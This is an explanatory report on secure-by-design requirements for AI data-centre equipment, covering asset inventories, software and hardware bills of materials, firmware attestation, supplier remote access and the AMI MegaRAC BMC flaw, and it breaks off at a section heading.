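# Secure-by-design requirements for AI data-centre infrastructure: software bills of materials, device authentication and supply-chain visibility

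## What the requirements protect and what they ask for

An AI data centre houses accelerator servers for training and running AI models, along with the power, cooling and control systems that keep them working. Accelerators are chips, most often graphics processors, that do very many calculations at once. The data centre's owner makes little of the equipment in it. Servers, network switches, pumps and circuit breakers come from many manufacturers, which in turn buy parts and code from others. A weakness introduced by any of these suppliers can reach the data centre without the owner's knowledge.

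Secure-by-design requirements are rules in laws, standards or purchase contracts that hold manufacturers responsible for such weaknesses and require them to show the buyer evidence. For data-centre equipment, they mainly require a list of the software inside each product, cryptographic proof of a device's identity and firmware, and disclosure of who made the device and who can still access it. Firmware is the software stored in a device's own memory that starts the device and runs its hardware, below any operating system.

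### The computing zones and the plant around them

*AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) divides the computing environment into four zones. The paper is a draft (SP 800-239) from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that writes much of the country's technical guidance on computer security. It adapts NIST's earlier plan for scientific supercomputers.

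The computing zone holds the accelerator servers. Very fast links join the accelerators within a rack, and a high-speed network joins the racks, so that thousands of chips can work on one training job. The data storage zone holds the training data and the models, including their weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. It also exchanges data with systems outside the building. Users and administrators enter through the access zone, where a gateway passes each request for an AI answer to a suitable server and often logs both the request and the response. Administrators use the management zone to configure the other zones, schedule jobs and watch for intrusions.

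Nearly every server is linked to the management zone by a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small, separate computer on the motherboard that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when it is switched off. BMCs usually communicate over a different network from the one that carries the AI work.

The plant that supplies power and cooling surrounds these zones. Electricity arrives from the grid through a substation, and transformers step its voltage down. Switchgear, an assembly of breakers and switches, distributes the power and cuts off faulty circuits. If the grid fails, batteries carry the load until generators start. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers, pumps and fans move out of the building. The densest accelerator racks need liquid coolant piped to the chips.

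Computers that sense or control physical equipment of this kind are operational technology (OT). NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) includes industrial control systems, building automation and physical access control among its examples. The most prominent piece of OT in a data centre is the building management system (BMS), which supervises cooling, ventilation, power and access. It is separate from a BMC, which is part of a server. In an August 2026 blog post, Keith Stouffer and Michael Galler of NIST write that such systems also run fire alarms and lighting, and warn that the risk of attack rises significantly as owners connect them to corporate networks and the cloud.

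Large sites often also use data-centre infrastructure management software. According to *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence* (Lee, 2025), this software can find spare capacity in a rack, budget power for each server and draw diagrams of the electrical load. Those diagrams would be as useful to an intruder as they are to the operator.

### What an attacker could want

The most obvious target for theft is a model, because it is expensive to train and its weights can be copied like any other file. According to Lee, a thief could use the weights to build a similar model with fewer resources, introduce vulnerabilities or bias the outputs.

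Guo and Tomlinson rank firmware attacks among the most significant threats to an AI data centre and describe a route through the BMC. An intruder who controls a BMC can change start-up settings, install firmware and decide how the server boots, and can therefore plant code in the UEFI firmware, the low-level program that starts the operating system. Such code runs with the highest privileges and remains after the operating system is reinstalled or the disk replaced. Security software on the server then runs on top of code that the attacker controls, which puts the attacker in a good position to copy weights. Confidential computing, in which the processor keeps data encrypted and isolated even from the server's own operating system, would limit this route but not close the others.

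Controlling a chiller helps a thief steal model weights only if the plant's network connects to the servers' network, or if the building management system (BMS) also runs the door locks, as it does in many buildings.

An attacker with the subtler aim of sabotage might leave the data centre running but corrupt what it produces. Defective chips already do this by accident when they return a wrong result without reporting an error, and the wrong result passes into the training run. Guo and Tomlinson also cite research in which attackers disturbed the memory of graphics processors and substantially degraded the accuracy of the models on them. They note that hardware in these buildings fails daily, sometimes hourly. An operator used to this could easily mistake deliberate damage for ordinary failure, at least for a while.

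Shutting down the data centre is a cruder attack, and supporting equipment such as cooling is a better target for it than the servers. Without cooling, accelerators must slow down or switch off within minutes, and the failure of a single server can halt a training run that has been going for weeks. In 2021 an accidental failure in network devices took part of Amazon Web Services offline for five hours, and Lee puts the lost revenue at $34 million.

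WilmerHale's *Data Center Security* (2026) reports that in October 2026 attackers took over refrigeration controllers at hundreds of French supermarkets and raised the temperatures, and the affected stores had to throw stock away. WilmerHale is a law firm that sells advice to data-centre developers, so it has reason to stress the danger, and the comparison is loose. A large data centre has engineers on shift and chips that protect themselves from heat, so a similar attack would more likely cause downtime than ruin hardware. But a supermarket's refrigeration controller does much the same job as a chiller's, and the case shows that attackers can tamper with cooling at many sites in one campaign.

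Duplicate equipment is the usual protection against breakdowns, but it helps less against an attacker because two chillers with the same firmware share the same flaws. WilmerHale therefore advises owners to check whether their redundant systems depend on one vendor, one firmware or one control path.

### Finding the vulnerable parts

When someone discloses a flaw in software or hardware, it receives a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The identifier usually comes with a description of the affected component, but often not with a list of the finished products that contain it. A flawed library for encrypting web traffic might be in a BMC, a network switch and a chiller controller from three different makers, and none of the labels would mention it.

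A software bill of materials (SBOM) is a machine-readable list of the components in a piece of software and how they depend on one another. An operator who holds an SBOM for every product can search them all for a flawed library on the day its CVE appears. Without them, the operator has to write to each supplier and wait. The delay matters more than it used to. Guo and Tomlinson report that the mean time between the publication of a CVE and the first confirmed attack on it has fallen by "more than 1,000" since 2018 (they give no unit, but presumably mean days).

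An SBOM helps only with flaws that somebody has already found, and it doesn't fix them. A list of component names also won't show that a component has been substituted. In December 2022 attackers inserted a malicious package, torchtriton, into the supply chain of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. The package had the same name as a genuine one, so an inventory that listed only names would have looked correct.

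### Keeping out false devices and commands

Protecting against substitution requires cryptography, mostly digital signatures. A maker holds a secret number, the private key, and publishes a matching public key. The maker uses the private key to compute a signature for a particular file. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature came from the holder of the private key and that nobody has altered the file since. A server that checks signatures will reject firmware from anyone but the maker, but it will still accept bad firmware that the maker has signed, including firmware that an intruder inserted into the maker's production process before signing.

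A signature identifies a device only if the recipient knows whose public key verifies it. A certificate links that key to a name, such as a manufacturer and serial number, in a statement signed by an authority that both sides trust. In device authentication, a controller checks that it is talking to the real pump by sending a new random number, which the pump signs with its private key and returns with its certificate. An impostor without the private key cannot produce the signature, and cannot reuse one from an earlier exchange because the number is different each time.

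Buyers who ask for "encrypted communications" may not get the authentication they need. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, while authentication establishes who sent it and that it arrived unaltered. Without authentication, a device can have an encrypted connection to an impostor. If a pump receives an order to stop, confirming that the order came from the plant's own controller matters much more than hiding it from eavesdroppers.

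A genuine device can run the wrong firmware, so operators need to check its firmware as well as its identity. Attestation is a device's signed report of which firmware it is running. It depends on a root of trust, the part of a device, usually in silicon, that the other checks assume is correct. As the device starts, it computes a short digest of each piece of firmware before running it. Changing even one bit of the firmware changes the digest. The device signs the digests and sends them to the operator's checking software, which compares them with known-good values. An unexpected digest is a reason to keep the server off the network. An expected digest shows only that the device runs the approved version, so the operator still needs the SBOM to find out whether that version contains a newly disclosed flaw.

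### Knowing the suppliers

These checks all depend on the maker being honest and competent. An update would carry a valid signature even if the supplier were acting on a hostile government's orders or an attacker had stolen its signing key. Supply-chain visibility is for cases where the maker may not be honest or competent. It means knowing who made each product and component, who can update it and who can reach it remotely.

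WilmerHale advises developers to find out who ultimately owns each vendor of power, cooling, control, security and network systems, and where suppliers design, manufacture, program, update and service the equipment and its firmware. The firm also wants contracts to require suppliers to disclose origin and ownership, provide bills of materials and use authenticated updates. A buyer can use this information to decide whether to refuse a product or close a remote connection, and which spare parts to hold.

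The public evidence on compromised suppliers is uneven. Lee treats as fact a 2018 story that Chinese agents had tampered with server boards from the American manufacturer Supermicro, but Supermicro and the large customers named in the story denied it, and nobody has publicly produced a tampered board. Lee also cites a 2024 ransomware attack on Bender, a German company that supplies power equipment for data centres. She writes that it affected a data centre's power and operations, but the only access she specifies is to account, financial and banking data. Hidden changes to hardware are possible, and Guo and Tomlinson also warn of them. A stronger reason to know one's suppliers is that an attacker who breaks into a vendor with a remote connection to the chillers can use that connection to get into the data centre.

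### Who carries the burden

Secure by design is the principle that makers should build security into their products instead of leaving the burden to buyers. Its present form dates from 2023, when the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), with other American agencies and several foreign partners, published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk*. The guidance asked software makers to take responsibility for their customers' security, be open about flaws and make security a matter for senior management. For instance, makers were to eliminate default passwords and provide security logs at no extra charge. The argument is that a maker can remove a flaw once for everybody, whereas thousands of buyers must each find it and work around it, and few of them can inspect firmware at all.

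Guo and Tomlinson use "security-by-design" more loosely, to mean considering security from the start of a data centre's life. That is mostly a task for whoever builds and runs it. Someone drafting a requirement needs to know which sense applies, because the two put the work on different companies.

CISA's guidance was voluntary, whereas a mandate carries a penalty for noncompliance, set by law, regulation or contract. Buyers can write such penalties into their own contracts, but their bargaining power varies. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply of AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured, with intense demand shortening the time between products. Customers waiting for accelerators therefore have little power to negotiate security terms.

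### How far NIST's draft goes

NIST released SP 800-239 on 27 July 2026 and took comments until 25 September. It is voluntary for private companies, but the law firm Wiley Rein points out in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that earlier NIST publications became obligations for federal contractors, and it expects that this one may reach procurement contracts too.

The draft covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the OT for power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel to "a correlative initiative". They do discuss supply-chain threats and recommend hardware roots of trust, but only in general terms, without clauses that a buyer could put in a contract. They also say that established standards for AI data-centre security are lacking.

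In late August NIST's publication record for Guo and Tomlinson still listed only the July version, and no final text appears to have followed. The companion on OT does not seem to have appeared either, although OT was on the programme of the agency's July workshop, NIST's *Securing AI Data Center*, along with the supply chain, power and personnel. The nearest substitute is the draft fourth revision of NIST's general *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2026), released on 21 September and open for comment until 30 November. It has new material on building automation and fuller guidance on keeping an inventory of equipment and monitoring networks, but NIST does not present it as the AI data-centre companion. The National Security Agency has also issued OT guidance, chiefly for national security systems, military networks and defence contractors.

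The companion may appear under more than one name, because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs US agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology*, the new term covers the same technologies.

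## Map the equipment, its suppliers and the components inside it

Until NIST publishes a companion on power and cooling, data-centre owners have to adapt guidance from other industries. That guidance starts with an inventory, a regularly updated list of the devices on site. The list should cover every device that runs software, with enough detail to show whether a newly disclosed flaw affects a device and who outside the company can change that device.

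Many organisations have no such list. In a Ponemon Institute survey of 620 IT and security practitioners, only 42% said their organisation had an asset inventory programme, according to IT Brew's *NCSC and CISA offer guidance* (2025). The survey was not about OT, where the figure could well be lower because much of the equipment is old and hard to query safely.

### What to record

*Foundations for OT Cybersecurity* (2025), which CISA produced with eight US and foreign partners, gives a usable procedure for building an inventory. An owner first decides which sites and systems the inventory covers and who is responsible for the data. Staff then find the devices by inspecting the site and surveying the network, and record each one's attributes. They sort the devices by function or importance and map the connections between groups. They put the results in a central database and update it whenever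 equipment arrives, changes or leaves, even during an emergency repair.

CISA developed sample classifications with oil and gas, electricity and water companies, but none for data centres. Data-centre owners have to draw up their own, and the list will be long. Nozomi Networks' *Data Center Infrastructure* estimates that a large data centre has hundreds of systems for ventilation, cooling, backup power and similar functions, plus cameras, badge readers and fire suppression. The estimate is plausible, though Nozomi sells monitoring for such systems.

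CISA's template has 32 fields, 14 of them high priority, including manufacturer, model, network address, location and user accounts. It was meant for finding and protecting devices more than for tracing who supplied what is inside them. Firmware version is only a medium priority, and there is no field for the firmware's author, the route that updates take or the supplier's remote access. An AI data centre should add these and treat them as high priority:

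- The firmware supplier, which is often not the company whose name is on the box.
- The exact firmware version, in the brand's numbering and, if it differs, in the firmware supplier's.
- The update channel, meaning how new firmware reaches the device (over the internet, from the operator's own server or on a technician's USB stick) and whose signature the device checks.
- Remote access, meaning which outside companies can connect, by what route and at what hours, and whether they can change settings or only read them.

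The owner also has to decide how finely to divide the equipment. According to *AI is Critical Infrastructure*, by Eclypsium, which sells firmware security tools, a single AI server can carry components from dozens of vendors, each with its own firmware. Giving every component its own row would be unmanageable across thousands of servers, so a sensible rule is to give a row to anything with its own network address or its own updates. A BMC then gets a separate row from its server, and the smaller parts go into the bills of materials attached to each product.

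### Finding devices without stopping the plant

Much of the information already exists. *Creating and maintaining a definitive view of your Operational Technology (OT) Architecture*, from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises owners to begin with design documents, the configuration files of controllers and network switches, and the memories of engineers who have worked on the site. These show what somebody intended to install. To find out what is there now, owners can monitor network traffic, query the connected devices or walk round the building.

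In passive discovery, a sensor receives a copy of the traffic passing through a network switch and identifies which devices are communicating and which protocols they use. It sends nothing to the devices, so it cannot disturb them, but it also cannot detect a device that stays silent. A standby generator's controller may send almost nothing until a test or a power cut, so a week of listening could miss it. Sensors also need to be in the right places, because one on the network that carries AI work will not detect the baseboard management controllers (BMCs), which usually have their own network. Even when a sensor detects a device, the traffic may not contain its firmware version, and encryption hides more of the detail.

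In active scanning, software sends a query to each network address and records the reply. This is the quickest way to record a device's model and firmware version, because the software can request them directly. However, old controllers have little processing power, and NCSC warns that a scan can slow, freeze or crash them. A crash in a cooling controller is the kind of event the inventory is meant to help prevent. NCSC therefore advises owners to scan using the device's own industrial protocol, and only with a method that the original manufacturer has tested and approved. The scan should take place in a maintenance window, and the security team should know its date, time and scope in advance so that staff do not mistake an intruder's scan for the planned one.

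A network scan will not find equipment without a network address. Many sensors and valves communicate over a serial line or a fieldbus, an industrial cable that several simple devices share. The scan may find the gateway at the end of the cable but not the devices behind it.

In a manual survey, staff take the drawings round the building, open cabinets and read labels. This is the best way to find isolated equipment, or a device that someone has fitted with its own modem. It is slow, and the survey starts to go out of date as soon as somebody replaces a part. Some cabinets are unsafe to open while the plant is running. Labels give the brand and model, but seldom the current firmware version and almost never who wrote it.

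None of the three methods reliably identifies the firmware supplier. Software can look up a manufacturer from the hardware address in network traffic, but CISA cautions that this may be only the maker of the network card. The owner has to ask the company whose brand is on the equipment, preferably before signing the purchase contract.

The methods are most useful when staff compare their results. A device that appears in the network traffic but not in the drawings was either added without being documented or should not be there. A device that appears in the drawings but never in the traffic may be switched off, gone, or communicating over a link that nobody monitors.

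There is little public evidence on which combination works best. NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds demonstration systems with commercial products, has proposed to test them. *Asset Management as a Foundation for Operational Technology Cybersecurity* (Powell, Tang and colleagues, 2026) describes a project that would start with discovery, then record device settings and control changes. The project would use laboratory equipment at NCCoE and MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Its scope includes building management systems, so its results should apply to data centres.

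The document is a draft plan, open for comment until 31 July 2026, and its wording does not confirm that the project will go ahead. The minimum inventory it describes covers each asset's type, version and protocols, but again leaves out suppliers and update channels. NIST says in its announcement, *New NCCoE Project*, that the work is urgent because AI is speeding up both the discovery and the exploitation of flaws.

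### Connections that suppliers keep open

Remote access needs a separate search because owners are more likely to get this field wrong than any other. Nozomi writes that dozens of vendors can reach systems in a typical data centre, many of them around the clock and often with little security in between. Some contracts require this access. NCSC gives the example of a supplier that insists on a permanent connection, which prevents the owner from opening access only when a technician needs it. It advises owners to remove such terms where they can. Where they cannot, they should restrict the supplier to the equipment it services and monitor what it does there.

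Other connections may not appear in any contract. NCSC warns of 4G modems inside equipment, which give the supplier a route into the device, and perhaps into the wider network, that bypasses the owner's firewall. Bluetooth or Wi-Fi that an installer used for configuration may still be on years later. A passive sensor on the wired network would not detect these radio links. The owner has to ask the supplier what radios the product contains, then check by opening a sample unit or scanning for radio signals. WilmerHale suggests identifying, during planning, which systems could communicate externally, through which channels and with whom.

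Owners also expose equipment themselves. Nozomi reports that in 2022 researchers at Cyble, a security company, found 20,000 data-centre infrastructure management tools and applications reachable from the open internet, many still with their factory passwords. The count is four years old and does not show how large the sites were. But there is no good reason for such software to be on the open internet, and an owner can check for this in an afternoon.

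A supplier's connections also create a risk that no single customer can see. In 2021, attackers breached Verkada, a maker of internet-connected cameras, and reached the live feeds of roughly 150,000 cameras at businesses, hospitals and other sites.

### Ranking devices by what control of them would allow

With thousands of rows in the inventory, the owner has to decide which to deal with first. NCSC recommends recording each device's criticality, exposure and availability. Criticality is how much the device's failure would harm the business, safety or security. Exposure is how easily an attacker could reach it, which depends on its connections and on who can physically touch it. Availability is whether and when it can be taken out of service.

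A device's importance and its exposure to attack can suggest different update priorities. NCSC compares a safety controller, which is vital but has few connections, with a firewall that handles outside traffic. The firewall matters less to the process, but an owner might update it first because attackers can reach it. If the firewall is one of a pair, staff can update them one at a time without interrupting anything.

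Failure is a poor guide to compromise, however. A broken device stops doing its job, whereas a device under an attacker's control can do other things, including things its designers never intended. The difference is large for common data-centre equipment:

| Device | If it fails | If an attacker controls it |
|---|---|---|
| BMC in an accelerator server | The server usually keeps running, but staff cannot manage it remotely | The attacker can shut the server down, replace its firmware and perhaps attack other BMCs on the same network |
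| Chiller controller | A standby chiller takes over | The attacker can stop the chiller, and the standby too if it has the same flaw |
| Building management system | Local controllers often carry on with their last settings | The attacker can change cooling and ventilation across the building, and in many buildings open doors |
| Supplier's remote-access gateway | Technicians have to visit the site | The attacker can reach whatever the supplier services |
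| Security camera | Guards lose one view | The attacker has a place from which to explore the network |

A ranking by the consequences of failure would put the chiller controller and the building management system first, and the BMC and the gateway near the bottom. The BMC and the gateway would join the building management system near the top if the ranking were based on what an attacker could do by controlling each device. The camera can stay near the bottom if it is on an isolated network, but not if it shares a network with the building management system.

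Devices with the same firmware should also share a rank, because an attacker who can compromise one can probably compromise them all. A thousand identical BMCs are therefore one large risk, even if the data centre could manage without any one of the servers.

An attacker could use the finished record to decide where to start. NCSC calls it a high-value target and notes that stolen information about OT stays useful for longer than information about office computers, because the equipment remains in service for so long. Owners should limit access to people who need it and keep a backup that ransomware cannot reach, since the record will be most useful when other systems are down.

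### One supplier's code under many brands

Buying servers from several brands gives little protection if the brands all buy their firmware from the same company. AMI, formerly American Megatrends, writes MegaRAC, a firmware package for BMCs. Server makers adapt it, give it their own version numbers and sell it under their own names. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical AMI BMC Vulnerability Exposes Servers to Disruption, Takeover*, AMI's BMC technology is in millions of devices, including products from Asus, Dell, Gigabyte, HPE, Huawei, Lenovo and Nvidia.

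On 11 March 2025 AMI disclosed a flaw in MegaRAC, CVE-2024-54085, that lets an attacker bypass the login of the BMC's remote management interface. The CVE Program's *Redfish Authentication Bypass* (2025), the official record of the flaw, gives it a severity of 10.0, the maximum. Eclypsium, whose researchers found the flaw, explains in *Remotely Exploitable AMI Vulnerabilities Introduce Risk In Cloud Infrastructure Supply Chain* that an intruder could control the server, install malicious firmware, damage components or make the machine restart endlessly. From one BMC the intruder might send the same commands to every other BMC on the management network.

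Eclypsium scores the flaw's severity at 10.0 where the management interface is open to the internet and 9.4 where an attacker must first get onto a neighbouring network. It found roughly 1,000 potentially vulnerable interfaces on the internet. An attacker already inside a company's network could presumably have reached many more.

The exact number of affected brands is unclear. Eclypsium confirmed the flaw in an HPE server and an Asus server by running their firmware, and in an ASRock Rack device by reading its code without running it. Lenovo published an advisory, as did Gigabyte (*AMI MegaRAC SPx Redfish Authentication Bypass Vulnerability*, 2025), and the CVE record links to one from NetApp, which makes storage systems. Eclypsium estimates that over a dozen manufacturers use AMI's firmware, but not all of them necessarily shipped a vulnerable version.

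An owner also cannot tell from the brand which firmware a particular server runs. In a later video, Eclypsium lists Supermicro among the makers that use MegaRAC, then shows accelerator servers with Supermicro BMCs that do not have the vulnerable firmware. An owner who searched an inventory by brand would have flagged some unaffected servers and missed some affected ones.

The fix had to pass through the same companies as the original code. AMI gave a patch to the server makers, each maker had to build it into its own firmware, and each owner then had to take servers out of service to install it. HPE and Lenovo quickly published advisories. Field Effect's *ASUS issues own patch for severe AMI MegaRAC vulnerability* (2025) reported Asus's fix on 23 April, and Gigabyte published its advisory on 25 April, about six weeks after AMI's disclosure. Diligent patching before March would not have helped,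 because even the newest HPE firmware that Eclypsium tested was vulnerable.

Eclypsium knew of no attacks when it published its findings. On 25 June, 106 days after the disclosure, CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. Eclypsium believes it was the first BMC flaw on that list. The listing gave US federal agencies three weeks to patch or otherwise protect their servers, and Eclypsium expected them to struggle because some would still be waiting for their suppliers. The CVE record marks exploitation as active but names no victims, so the public evidence doesn't show how many attacks succeeded.

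Owners whose inventory recorded the firmware supplier could have searched it for MegaRAC on 11 March and restricted access to the management network around those servers, without waiting for each brand's notice. They would already have used that record for the three MegaRAC flaws that Eclypsium reported in December 2022, the two in January 2023 and the two in July 2023. One of the July flaws was so similar to the new one that Eclypsium could not tell whether AMI's earlier repair had been incomplete.

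They would also have needed the version number, which CISA's template ranks as only medium priority. AMI lists two affected ranges, from 12.0 up to but not including 12.7 and from 13.0 up to but not including 13.5. HPE numbers its firmware differently, so its vulnerable version 1.17 falls outside both ranges. Gigabyte's corrected version is 13.06.01, which looks older than 13.5, and therefore still vulnerable, if read as a decimal. Owners should therefore ask each brand for the corresponding AMI version or check the brand's own advisory.

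Shared code is also found outside BMCs. In July 2025 Wiz Research, a security team, disclosed a flaw in Nvidia's Container Toolkit, which lets isolated programs use accelerators. The flaw could let a malicious program escape its isolation and take full control of the server. Eclypsium notes that managed AI services at every major cloud provider depend on the toolkit, so customers relied on it even if they had never installed it.

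### Parts lists and places of origin

An SBOM would list a flawed piece of firmware code but not the chip that runs it. A hardware bill of materials (HBOM) lists a device's physical parts and their makers. NCSC suggests that buyers request both from manufacturers and use them to judge a product before buying it. It also refers buyers to CISA's HBOM framework.

Gigabyte's advisory on the MegaRAC flaw shows why it helps to know which components a product contains. It lists the corrected firmware by BMC chip, with one version for boards with the AST2600 and several for boards with the older AST2500, depending on their video connector or processor type. An owner who knew only the model name would have had to look up each product page. Chips can also have flaws of their own, and an HBOM would help owners find every product that contains a flawed chip. The HBOM should also list any cellular modem,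 but a supplier that wanted to hide one would leave it out, so it is still worth opening a sample unit.

Tracing country of origin helps show who could be forced to interfere with the equipment. WilmerHale tells developers to trace each stage from design to servicing. The stages need separate answers because a cooling unit assembled in one country may run firmware written in a second and receive updates from a third. The "made in" label gives only the place of assembly, and an HBOM names the makers of the parts but doesn't show who can send the device new code.

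A component's country of origin does not indicate the quality of its code. AMI is an American company, so a buyer who checked only for suppliers in hostile countries would not have flagged its MegaRAC firmware. Tracing origin helps protect against deliberate interference, while bills of materials help protect against ordinary mistakes.

### Where visibility stops

Suppliers often cannot answer these questions about their own products. At a conference panel in March 2026, Cassie Crossley, a supply-chain security executive, said that companies routinely send components to outside factories for assembly without knowing who handled them or what was embedded in them. A single product can also contain several versions of the same open-source component from different sources. Broadband Breakfast's *Law and Security Merge as Supply Chain Regulations Multiply* (2026) identifies Crossley as chief executive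 of VulNow, a start-up that detects vulnerabilities, and as the manager of more than 54,000 suppliers at Schneider Electric, a French maker of energy-management and industrial equipment. A manufacturer with that many direct suppliers must have far more companies behind them, and a data-centre owner has no contract with any of those companies.

Secrecy also limits mapping. Manufacturers may refuse to disclose parts lists because competitors could copy them or use them to estimate costs. They also keep firmware closed to inspection, which hampers even specialists. Eclypsium reports that Mandiant, a security company, had to devise new methods to extract and analyse evidence from proprietary routers when it investigated attacks on them.

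Crossley advised starting with the suppliers that matter most, since no company can map every dependency at once. Katherine McDaniel, a cybersecurity lawyer at T-Mobile, added on the same panel that companies should choose these suppliers by impact rather than spending, because an entire product line can depend on a cheap licence. An owner can use the ranking of devices to set the order, asking first about the firmware in BMCs, remote-access gateways and building management systems, and later about lobby screens.

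Timing also limits what an owner can demand. Chris Hale of Cisco told the panel that contract renewals at large companies can take three years, so questions left out of this year's purchase may have to wait for the next one. Until then, an owner can record the firmware supplier or remote access as "unknown" and rank the device as if the answer were bad.

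## Specify the software bill of materials

A contract that asks only for "an SBOM" lets the supplier decide what goes in it, and a list of the five best-known components would arguably comply. Buyers can avoid this by citing a published minimum. The current one is *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), which CISA issued on 29 July with the National Security Agency, the FBI and fifteen agencies from other countries. It replaced *The Minimum Elements For a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2021) from the US Department of Commerce's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

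The 2026 text has 17 data fields and six practices. Seven of the fields carry over from 2021, some under new names, and ten are new. CISA says it added them because SBOM tools have improved enough for buyers to demand more. The text creates no legal duty, so a buyer who wants it to bind a supplier has to cite it by title and date in the contract and settle the points that CISA left open.

### A worked entry

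Halden Cooling, an invented company, makes a chiller controller called the CC-40. Technicians set temperatures through a web page, which comes from PanelServe, a program that Halden licenses from Brightgate Software. PanelServe encrypts its connections with an open-source library, SlimTLS. SlimTLS contains LongSum, some arithmetic code that a developer copied from an unrecorded source years ago. An SBOM for the firmware describes all four pieces with the same eight fields:

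| Field | Firmware image | Component inside it | Component inside PanelServe | Component inside SlimTLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | CC-40 firmware | PanelServe | SlimTLS | LongSum |
| Producer | Halden Cooling | Brightgate Software | SlimTLS Project | Unknown provenance |
| Version | 4.2.1 | 2.8.0 | 1.14.2 | Unknown |
| Identifier | `pkg:generic/cc40@4.2.1` | `pkg:generic/panelserve@2.8.0` | `pkg:generic/slimtls@1.14.2` | Unknown |
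| Hash value (new) | 3b7e…91c4 | a05d…7f12 | c918…02be | Unknown |
| Hash algorithm (new) | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | SHA-256 | Unknown |
| Licence (new) | Proprietary | Proprietary | Apache-2.0 | Unknown |
| Dependency relationship | Includes PanelServe | Includes SlimTLS | Includes LongSum | Unknown |

The producer is the organisation that created the component, and it chooses the component's name and version. In 2021 the producer field was called "supplier name", which proved ambiguous when a distributor had passed on somebody else's software. CISA now allows several names for one component, so a search can still find a product that has changed its name.

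People may spell the same component's name differently, so each component also needs an identifier, a standard string that software can look up in a vulnerability database. The identifiers in the table are package URLs, which combine a component's type, name and version.

The hash value is a digest of the component's file, shortened here to fit the table. A buyer can compute the firmware file's digest using the listed hash algorithm and compare it with the listed value, which would expose a substitution like torchtriton. In 2021, NTIA recommended hashes but did not require them, partly because a tool that analyses a finished product may not have access to the original component's file.

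The licence sets the terms of use. CISA argues that a wrong or fraudulent licence can lead to copyright claims or loss of the producer's support, so the licence can matter even to a chiller's owner who would otherwise ignore it. The dependency relationship records what each component includes, so that a search tool can trace a flaw in SlimTLS to every CC-40 on the site.

The LongSum column is mostly "unknown" but still useful. If someone discloses a flaw in LongSum, the owner will know to ask Halden whether the copy in the CC-40 has it.

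Nine more fields describe the SBOM itself:

| Field | Entry | What the buyer learns |
|---|---|---|
| SBOM author | Halden Cooling | Who compiled the list |
| Author signature (new) | Signature made with Halden's private key | Whether anyone has altered the list |
| Data format name (new) | CycloneDX | Which tools can read it |
| Data format version (new) | 1.6 | Whether the tools still support it |
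| Generation context (new) | Build | At what stage Halden collected the data |
| Timestamp | 2026-09-14T08:30:00Z | When Halden last changed the list |
| Tool name (new) | FirmList | Which program generated it |
| Tool version (new) | 3.1 | Whether that release had a known fault |
| SBOM version (new) | 1.1 | Whether Halden has revised the list |

The SBOM version is separate from the firmware version. Halden shipped firmware 4.2.1 with version 1 of the SBOM, then issued version 1.1 when it noticed that LongSum was missing. Both versions had valid signatures, because a signature shows who made an SBOM, not whether it is complete.

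### SPDX or CycloneDX

An SBOM has to be machine-readable, because no owner could search thousands of them by hand. CISA identifies two formats in wide use, SPDX and CycloneDX. NTIA had also accepted a third, SWID tags, which CISA dropped because few tools support them.

| | SPDX | CycloneDX |
|---|---|---|
| Maintainer | Linux Foundation | OWASP, a software-security non-profit |
| Original purpose | Tracking open-source licences | Finding vulnerable components |
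| Formal standard | ISO/IEC 5962:2021 | ECMA-424 |
| Marking gaps | Set values for "no assertion" and "none" | A statement of whether each set of components is complete |
| Hardware parts | Limited | Can also serve as an HBOM |
| AI models and datasets | From version 3.0 | From version 1.5 |

Both formats can carry everything in the worked entry, so the choice matters less than the quality of the data. CISA advises buyers to accept any widely used, compatible format but refuse new SBOMs in outdated versions. Some commenters in 2021 wanted a single format, but NTIA declined to pick one because both were in active use and software can convert between them well.

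Conversion may lose data outside the core fields, because NTIA judged the formats interoperable only for those fields. It also changes the file, so the author's signature will no longer match. Owners should keep the original as well as the converted copy.

### How deep the list must go

In 2021 NTIA required only the top level of components, with enough detail to trace the rest, so Halden could have listed PanelServe without listing the components inside it. CISA now expects the list to cover every component, including those inside other components, with a separate entry for each copy whose details differ. This is meant to let a buyer conclude that a new flaw in a component does not affect the product if that component is not listed.

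The sentence "There is no minimum depth" in the 2026 text could cause disputes. Because the text also demands every component, the sentence presumably means that suppliers should not stop at any particular level. Drukarev (2026), in *CISA Releases the 2026 SBOM Minimum Elements*, reads it as requiring comprehensive coverage, but a reluctant supplier could read it as permission to stop early. To avoid this dispute, buyers should ask suppliers to list all components at every level and explicitly mark any point where their knowledge is incomplete.

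A supplier may link to separate SBOMs instead of putting everything in one file, but only if the buyer can open them all. For example, it would not be enough for Halden's SBOM to link to one that Brightgate shares only with its own customers.

For suppliers that cannot yet go this far, NTIA suggested setting the depth by number of levels or by component type, such as all components that are not open source. It also suggested that buyers could encourage suppliers to list more components by setting different terms for fixing flaws in listed and unlisted ones.

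### Firmware and embedded parts

CISA counts firmware as software but leaves the buyer to decide how to divide the product. A workable rule is to ask for one SBOM for each piece of firmware that the supplier can update separately, and a product-level SBOM that links to them. The chips belong in the HBOM.

An SBOM needs an extra field for firmware that a brand has adapted from another company's code, as server makers do with MegaRAC. CISA's dependency field records that one component includes another, and CISA suggests that SBOM authors can use it to list borrowed code. But none of the 17 fields is for the original version that a manufacturer adapted. Earlier CISA guidance covered these "heritage or pedigree" relationships, according to Inside Government Contracts' *CISA Releases Guidance on Minimum Expectations for Software Bill of Materials* (2024), and both formats can express them. Server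 buyers should ask for the original producer and version, which may be the most useful entry in a BMC's SBOM.

### Source, build or binary

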